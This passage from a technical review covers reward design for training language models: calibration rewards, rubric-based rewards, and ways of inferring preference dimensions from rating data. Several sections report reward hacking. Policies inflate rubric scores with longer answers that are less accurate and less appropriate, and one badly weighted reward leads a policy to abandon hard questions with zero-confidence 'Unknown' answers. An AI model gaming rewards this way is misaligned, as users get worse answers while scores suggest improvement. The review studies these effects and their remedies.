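The gap between $q$ and $a$ has to be squared. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same model would receive an average penalty of 0.48 by stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%, so training would reward it for claiming certainty.

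### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Their method, RLCR, has the policy write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence, and rewards it with

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If a policy has a chance $p$ of being right and states that chance as its confidence, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. In the example above, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.27 for stating 90%.

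The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often appropriate.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
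| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. When the team trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, calibration error on mathematics tests was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

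Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when the team told it to skip that reasoning, an instruction that cut the length of its answers by more than half.

### Too much weight on calibration

A developer who combines these two rewards can't choose the weights freely. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, a policy that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p - k\,p(1-p)$. With $k = 2$, this is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. The policy can get exactly zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence,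 so it gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions.

They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a similar version of HotpotQA. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
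| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of $k = 2$, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This weight barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. In theory, any weight up to 1 is safe. Normalising the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, would change their relative weight from prompt to prompt, so this guarantee would no longer apply.

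Calibration is also closely related to appropriate refusal. Tan and colleagues discuss a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer scores −3, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering and should abstain. In general, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. Averaging the quiz score over every threshold $t$, with weight $2(1-t)$, gives exactly the RLCR reward.

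*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Its models abstained more often as the threshold rose, while models trained with an earlier method abstained about equally often at every threshold.

### Questions without a checkable answer

A long answer can contain both right and wrong claims, so *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state a confidence for each claim and checks the claims against outside sources. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Both methods still compare confidence with a known outcome.

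Leng and colleagues' method doesn't need known outcomes. It trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 0.173 with ordinary preference training and 0.121 with this method. But the method uses raters' choices as a substitute for the truth, so if raters choose an assertive wrong answer, it teaches the model to be confident in that answer. The trained model did as well as before on MT-Bench, but that test doesn't measure calibration.

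There is little evidence about more subjective questions. Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, and Fein and colleagues tested mostly on checkable tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes subjective advice, creative writing and claims whose truth changes over time.

Calibration has no clear meaning for many such prompts. A developer can check a factual claim, such as whether antibiotics help most coughs, but can't check whether a poem was 80% right. Raters can still judge whether an answer sounds more certain than its evidence allows, although Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that assertive wording will bias that judgement too.

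### What to buy instead of more raters

Extra raters helped with noisy attributes such as coherence because their errors partly cancelled out. They don't help if most raters prefer assertive answers, because averaging more ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

The money is better spent on questions with known outcomes than on preference labels. A computer can use one correct answer to grade every attempt the policy makes at that question, including attempts by later versions of the policy, whereas a preference label covers only two answers. RLCR's main experiment needed 20,000 questions with answers and no human ratings of the policy's attempts.

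Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked a model each question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then used questions with known answers to convert this consistency into a confidence that matched the model's accuracy. For example, if the model was right only 60% of the time when 90% of its attempts agreed, 90% agreement would become 60% confidence. Finally, they trained GPT-4.1-mini to state that confidence after a single attempt.

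Without the conversion, the model learned to report its raw consistency, and its calibration error on a test of academic subjects was 0.31 instead of 0.05. But its AUROC was about the same, at 0.65 instead of 0.68. Raw consistency therefore ranked the model's answers almost as well, and using the known outcomes mostly corrected the scale of its reported confidence.

Correcting a scale doesn't take much data. Ten attempts at each question give 11 levels of consistency, and 100 questions at each level would be enough to estimate the accuracy at that level with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is 1,100 questions if they are spread evenly, but some levels are rare and would require a larger pool. If nobody has recorded the correct answers, it makes more sense to pay someone to find them than to ask several more people which answer they prefer.

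### Whether calibration carries over to other subjects

A model trained to be calibrated on trivia and mathematics may still be poorly calibrated on the questions its users ask. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21 on six other tests. This was about half the error of either comparison model, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA.

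Steyvers and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia together. On new questions from those subjects, its calibration error fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. The table shows its calibration error on three subjects it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Also trained to compare questions |
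|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions. The training may have taught the model to base its confidence on how consistent its answers were, and a model can repeat a popular misconception very consistently.

The last column shows results for a model also trained to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone didn't reliably improve the other, but training on both lowered the error on all three subjects compared with training only to state confidence. Calibration data should therefore cover several ways of expressing confidence as well as several subjects.

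Other results on whether calibration transfers are also mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and found better calibration than rival methods on graduate-level science questions and trivia. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that calibration corrections could fail to transfer even within mathematics. Corrections fitted to a standard set of school problems improved calibration on a harder version, but those fitted to the harder version generally worsened it on the standard set.

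Training a model on questions with known answers can teach it some calibration that carries over to new fields, but not enough for a developer to assume that the model will be well calibrated there. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, should include medical questions in training if possible, and keep others out of training to check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

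## Rubric rewards: a separate list of criteria for every prompt

A developer can judge almost any answer on correctness or tone, but some criteria matter for only one prompt. If a parent writes that a baby has a fever, a good answer depends on the baby's age, so "asks how old the baby is" is a useful criterion there but irrelevant to answers about tax. Since 2025, many researchers have therefore replaced the fixed set of attributes with a separate rubric for each prompt, which an AI judge uses to check every answer.

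### From fixed attributes to yes-or-no criteria

The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark students' work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. Most rubric rewards are atomic, whereas HelpSteer2's five scores form an analytic rubric.

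Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ in the rubric for prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The team set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfall criteria so that an answer earns points by avoiding the pitfall.

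Here is an invented rubric for the user with a three-week cough and leftover antibiotics. Answer A is the friendly one that names a dose, and answer B is the curt one that declines to name one. Answer C, which is new, is long and well informed but never tells the user to see a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to see a doctor | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
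| Explains that antibiotics do nothing for most coughs | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as breathlessness | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Suggests ways to ease the cough | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains how long coughs usually last | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids naming a dose for an unidentified drug | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 3.9, so answer A gets 0, B gets 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 and C gets 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74. The rubric gives the lowest score to A, the dangerous answer that won under the companion app's attribute weights. But it also ranks C above B, even though C fails to meet the only essential criterion.

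Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, though the single score doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### HealthBench and the first training results

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate set of physician-written criteria for each conversation. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The criteria fall under five axes, including accuracy and completeness, so a developer can still report scores for a few broad attributes.

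Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the training rubrics, guided by a reference answer to each prompt. The rubrics covered about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with 7 to 20 criteria each, or 140,000 to 400,000 criteria per subject. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. If the average rubric has 13 criteria and each is checked separately, one pass through a subject's prompts takes about 4.2 million verdicts. That is more than six times the estimated number of human ratings behind HelpSteer2, so the method is practical only with an AI judge.

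Compared with asking the judge for a score without a rubric, the best rubric reward raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. This supports writing separate criteria, although the generic list also differed in having equal weights and containing nothing from the reference answers.

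A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
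| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. When a model had a reference answer, the criteria it wrote worked about as well as criteria written by people. A developer with a limited budget may therefore get more from paying experts to write good answers than from paying them to write criteria.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have known answers.

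### What the CARMO theorem proves

There is also a theoretical argument against fixed lists. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a language model write criteria for each prompt before it scores the answers. They prove that for any finite list of fixed criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, there is some true reward $R$ for which

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

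The left side is the smallest average squared error achievable by predicting the reward with a weighted sum of the criteria, using weights $\alpha_i$ and a constant $\beta$. The right side is the error from always guessing the average reward. For this $R$, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts the reward better than the average does.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of possible scoring rules. Together, $n$ criteria and a constant span at most $n+1$ dimensions. If prompts and answers can vary in more than $n+1$ ways, some scoring rule is perpendicular to the constant and every criterion, so it has zero covariance with each criterion.

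Suppose half the users are experts who want technical language, the other half want plain language, and each group gets both kinds of answer equally often. An answer is worth 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. The criterion "uses technical language" then has no correlation with quality, because technical and plain answers each suit the user half the time. Adding a criterion for whether the user is an expert doesn't help, because a weighted sum of the two still can't predict quality. A prompt-specific rubric that asks for technical language for experts and plain language for everyone else scores every answer correctly.

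But the theorem shows only that a bad case exists, not that people's preferences resemble it. The proof takes a given list and constructs a reward for which that list fails. The same construction works against a rubric for a single prompt, which is also a finite list, so the theorem can't establish that prompt-specific rubrics are better. The theorem also covers only sums with fixed weights, whereas ArmoRM's gate changes the weights with the prompt. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed lists fail, and say explicitly that it doesn't refute how well such lists perform in complex real settings.

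The example is more useful to developers than the worst case. A fixed attribute works badly when more of it helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as with complexity or length. Correctness should work much better as a fixed attribute, because users nearly always want it.

### Higher scores for worse answers

A rubric reward can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

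The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, often credited answers for criteria they had not met. On medical prompts, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly credited at the first check, and 65% by the end of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, such as one of two required facts. In the rest, it credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted a claim on roughly the right topic instead of the exact one.

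A better judge didn't solve the second problem. The frontier models compared the original policy's answers with those it gave after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

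To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria about what an answer should contain, including facts, disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what to avoid, including checks that claims were true, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
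|---|---|---|---|
| Things to include | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Things to avoid | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Multiplying each change by its weight gives a rough idea of the incentive. The policy gained about 13.4 percentage points of reward by including more of what the criteria asked for, and lost 0.2 by avoiding less of what they penalised. If it had failed every criterion about things to avoid, it would have lost 4.4 points and still gained 9 overall. Dozens of criteria therefore gave very little protection against the harm that a theorem on omitted attributes would predict.

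Faults are harder to list than merits because an answer can go wrong in so many ways. A model can turn a good reference answer into a list of facts and warnings to include, but the reference doesn't show how another answer might mislead, ramble, sound too certain or get a detail slightly wrong. Faults are also harder to check for, because a judge can confirm that an answer mentions dehydration by finding one sentence but can rule out false claims only by checking every claim. And a policy may develop faults during training that nobody had seen when the rubric was written.

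Physicians also found it easier to list merits than faults, though their criteria were better balanced. HealthBench gives 76.1% of the weight to criteria about things to include and 22.5% to criteria about things to avoid.

The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run the obvious test, retraining the policy with more weight on faults, and they had enough computing power for only one training run per setting. But they found that answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones, as training went on, which I would expect from a reward given mostly for what an answer includes.

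### How accuracy changes with the number of criteria

A longer rubric can still help a judge choose between two answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests this on pairs of AI-generated images, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. For each labelled pair, a model wrote 1 to 20 candidate rubrics explaining why people preferred one image. A model then merged the candidates that passed a check into one structured rubric for the judge.

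| Candidate rubrics per labelled pair | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

Increasing the number of explanations merged into the rubric from 1 to 5 added only 0.4 points of accuracy, which is about the sampling error for a single accuracy figure on the 14,400 test pairs. Going from 5 to 20 added 4.2 points, so accuracy hadn't levelled off. However, the number of explanations isn't the number of criteria in the merged rubric, because one explanation can contain several criteria and different explanations can repeat each other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a rubric should have 5 items or 20.

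The closest study of text agrees that adding criteria helps, but found that new criteria soon became repetitive. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a model write criteria that explained raters' choices in HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept criteria that differed most from those already chosen. After 70 preference pairs they had about 60 criteria, which they organised into five dimensions:

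- factual accuracy and consistency
- compliance with the user's requirements
- clarity and structure
- complete and coherent coverage
- fidelity to the story or context

Removing any one of these dimensions lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points, so all five were useful. The team didn't report how accuracy changed as the list grew from 1 criterion to 60, so the text results neither confirm nor contradict the steady rise for images. Their stopping rule was based on how similar the criteria's wording was and included a penalty for overlap, so the figure of 60 depends partly on how they set that penalty.

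The same study suggests that a rubric mostly helps a judge use knowledge it already has. With the five-dimension rubric, Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2%. The same rubric raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Rubrics can greatly reduce the number of new labels a developer needs, but only if the developer has a capable judge.

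### ProRubric: all the criteria in a group must hold

Two papers from autumn 2026 keep the long lists of criteria but group them into a few dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same decline in quality that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, and attributes much of it to adding up the criterion scores, not just to what the list omits. Under a weighted sum, a policy can offset missing the most important decision with several easy extras, as answer C did.

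The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well it meets HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness measures how well it meets separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

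The problem was visible in the reward before any training. Editing the original model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, g_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad g_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

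Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. The product $g_k$ is therefore 1 only when every criterion holds. The group's weight $W_k$ is the sum of its criteria's weights.

In the cough example, suppose the criteria about seeing a doctor, what antibiotics do and not naming a dose form one group with a total weight of 2.6, and the other three criteria form a second group with a total weight of 1.3. Answer B completes only the first group and gets 0.67, while Answer C completes only the second and gets 0.33, so the ranking reverses.

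The result depends on how the criteria are grouped, though. If the criteria on warning signs and seeing a doctor form one group, the two on antibiotics form another, and the two optional ones form a third, B gets 0.41 and C gets 0.56. C wins again because completing one group can still make up for failing another.

Grouping also makes the gain from learning one criterion depend on how often the policy meets the others in its group. Under the first grouping, if the policy independently meets each of the other two criteria in the doctor's group 90% of the time, learning to always tell users to see a doctor would add 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.54 to its average reward. If it meets each of them only 20% of the time, the gain would be about 0.03. Under the weighted sum, the gain would be 0.26 in both cases.

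ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that meets the clause gets none of the group's points, whatever else it contains. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
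| Same criteria in groups, no other changes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing only how the criteria are combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts makes answers less appropriate. It is weaker evidence that ProRubric's particular groups help, because a judge that read the original list of criteria and gave one overall score did just as well.

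None of these rewards restored the original model's appropriateness. Fine-tuning on example answers did, with a score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric scored 65.1%. A developer who mainly wants appropriate medical answers should therefore try fine-tuning on good examples before building an elaborate reward.

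The effect of the weighted sum also depends on the subject. It lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often gave credit for merely mentioning something, which strengthens the incentive to collect easy points.

### Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence: balancing five dimensions

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) is named for a pattern in which the total rubric score rises during training while parts of it fall. Xia, Xu and Shi chose five dimensions for chat rubrics by hand (instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety) and had GPT-5.4 assign every criterion to one of them. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stagnated, and the score for conciseness, which made up a third of communication style's weight,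 fell steadily.

One cause is that some dimensions have many more criteria than others. If eight criteria concern content and two concern style, an equally weighted sum gives content 80% of the reward. The team's first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, normalises each dimension separately, as GDPO does with rewards, and gives the dimensions equal weights. Most prompts' rubrics cover only some of the five dimensions, so it averages only those.

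The table shows average scores late in training, when reward hacking usually appears. "Dropout" ignores randomly chosen criteria during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. The "Dropout" column gives the better of two versions.

| Test | Before training | Weighted sum | Dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
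| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Balancing helped most in chat and science, where the weights had been most uneven. In medicine, it did no better than dropout. The HealthBench result also measures coverage, which rose in the ProRubric experiments while appropriateness fell. The result therefore doesn't show that the medical answers were better overall.

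When the team weighted the five scores equally without first putting them on the same scale, the chat result was 64.8, worse than with the ordinary weighted sum. Dimensions with widely spread scores now dominated the result, instead of those with many criteria.

Balancing can't help with a quality that the rubric never mentions. For this, Xia and colleagues add a score from an ordinary preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, after removing whatever the rubric dimensions already predict. With one rubric dimension and both scores on the same scale, the remainder is

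$$u = \frac{p - \rho d}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $p$ is the preference score, $d$ is the rubric score and $\rho$ is their correlation. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6. An answer that scores +1 on both has a remainder of 0.5, because the rubric already accounts for much of the preference. If it scores +1 on preference but −1 on the rubric, the remainder is 2. The method recovers one combined signal for everything the rubric missed, so it can't tell a developer which attributes to add.

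The team tested this second remedy only on chat. On Arena-Hard, the rubric's weighted sum scored 67.4, the preference score alone 77.1, a simple sum of the two 78.1, and the combination of balanced dimensions with the remainder 79.6. The preference score alone beat the detailed rubric by almost ten points, though Arena-Hard compares answers on overall quality and so favours a reward model trained on overall preferences. Adding the rubric by the last method raised the preference score's result by 2.5 points.

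## Counting the dimensions in existing preference data

The remainder that Xia and colleagues add to a rubric score can show that people value something the rubric omits, but not what it is. Other researchers have looked for such missing attributes by inferring the reasons behind choices people have already made. This also gives estimates of how many distinct preferences a dataset contains. The estimates vary from about two to about a hundred, largely because the methods count different things.

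### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started from 33,000 of its conversations. They dropped ties, non-English conversations and conversations with more than one turn, which left 18,319 pairs of answers. They then worked in three steps:

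1. GPT-4o read each question, both answers and the user's vote, and listed likely reasons for the vote. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons.
2. GPT-4o grouped reasons with similar meanings, working through them in small batches, until 230 groups remained.
3. The researchers kept only the groups that appeared in at least 1% of the pairs, which left 21 categories.

The most common reasons were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%), relevance (15%) and engagement (11%). Most pairs have two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

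The paper's main result is that these 21 categories capture over 89% of people's preferences, but it describes this figure in three ways. It is a share of "preference variation across individuals" in the abstract, of the dataset in a figure caption, and of the 4,469 distinct reasons in the description of the method. Even the last is hard to reproduce, because the counts listed for the 21 categories add up to only 2,752 reasons, or 62%.

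A share of distinct reasons depends heavily on how many ways GPT-4o worded the same idea, and it doesn't measure a share of the variance in people's choices. Conciseness covers 28 of the distinct reasons but appears in 15% of pairs, while diversity (offering variety or several viewpoints) covers 160 and appears in 3%. To find out how much of the variance the categories explain, the researchers would have had to use them to predict votes they hadn't shown GPT-4o.

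### How the cut-off and the data shape the count

The number 21 comes directly from the 1% cut-off.

| Minimum share of pairs | Categories left |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| 1% | 21 |
| 2% | 13 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 6 |

Category frequencies tail off gradually, with no natural cutoff at 1%. The rarest categories kept appear in 1.13%, 1.16% and 1.30% of pairs.

A frequency cut-off also removes attributes that matter a great deal on a few prompts. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how language models judge answers, uses a much longer list of 87 attributes. Verbosity applies to 44% of its items, politeness to 12% and internal consistency to 6%. A 10% cut-off would discard internal consistency, even though self-contradiction is usually a worse fault than verbosity.

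None of the 21 categories concerns refusal, safety or calibration. One likely reason is that the prompt asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for each vote. The data also affected the list. Many of the questions were technical, and the models ranged from small, weak ones to GPT-4, so answers often differed in basic clarity and accuracy. The reasons also varied by topic. Humour and engagement almost never came up in computing questions, but were more common than average in the arts and humanities. The same method could produce a different list from medical questions, or from answers by stronger models.

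Vodrahalli and colleagues also checked the reasons with 50 people recruited online, who did 20 tasks each. Each task showed a question, two answers and which answer people had preferred. Participants ticked every reason they thought applied from a list made up of GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons drawn from wider sets, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time, far more often than a random one, and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real preferences.

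The check is good evidence that GPT-4o's reasons are plausible, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. Participants were explaining a stranger's choice, and someone who has just ticked a plausible reason has little cause to think of another.

Training on a category's pairs also doesn't always improve the quality the category is named for. The team trained two small models on each category's pairs separately, and the intended quality improved significantly in only about 40% of cases. The conciseness pairs shortened one model's answers by about 60%, but the clarity pairs made the other model's answers less clear, according to an AI judge.

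### Finding the differences before looking at the votes

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first work out how the answers in a dataset differ, ignoring the votes, and then test which differences predict the votes. They don't ask a model to guess why people voted as they did.

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The team subtracts one answer's list from the other's and gives the result to a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes it with 32 features. Only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. The network learns to rebuild the difference from those few features, so each comes to represent a kind of difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of what it represents.

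GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. To test the description, a smaller model reads up to 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that fits it better. The team keeps the feature only if these choices correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, and 18 were also distinct from one another.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes:

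$$\Pr(\text{raters choose A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta_j$ is positive, raters tend to choose the answer with more of feature $j$ when the two answers are equally long.

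The team used the AUC (called the AUROC in the calibration studies) to measure how well all the features together predict votes. Here it shows how well the predictor separates pairs where raters chose A from pairs where they chose B, and guessing again scores 0.5. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset.

| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
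|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena's newer name) | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| **Average** | **0.766** | **0.672** | **67%** |

These results cover only part of what people want from a language model. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness may largely decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. The count of 32 therefore leaves out much of correctness, the attribute that mattered most in HelpSteer2.

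The result on Anthropic's data may be poor because the features describe only the answers, and whether an answer is good also depends on the prompt. Refusing, for example, is often right when the prompt was written to provoke harm but wrong when it is an ordinary request. When the team let a predictor based on embeddings take account of how the prompt and the answers interact, its AUC on this dataset rose from 0.647 to 0.674. That is still far below the reward model's 0.789, so the prompt may explain only some of the gap.

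The researchers also chose the number of features. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 that were distinct and well described, while one with 128 produced 72. Across the datasets, using more features didn't improve predictions of the votes. A dataset can therefore contain many differences that people could name, even if a few dozen of them predict the votes as well as the full set.

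Some evidence suggests that the features reflect raters' actual reasons. Raters for Community Alignment explained some of their choices in writing, and the autoencoder did not use these explanations. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The method of Movva and colleagues separates measurable preferences, on which the answers differ, from expressed ones, which also predict raters' choices.

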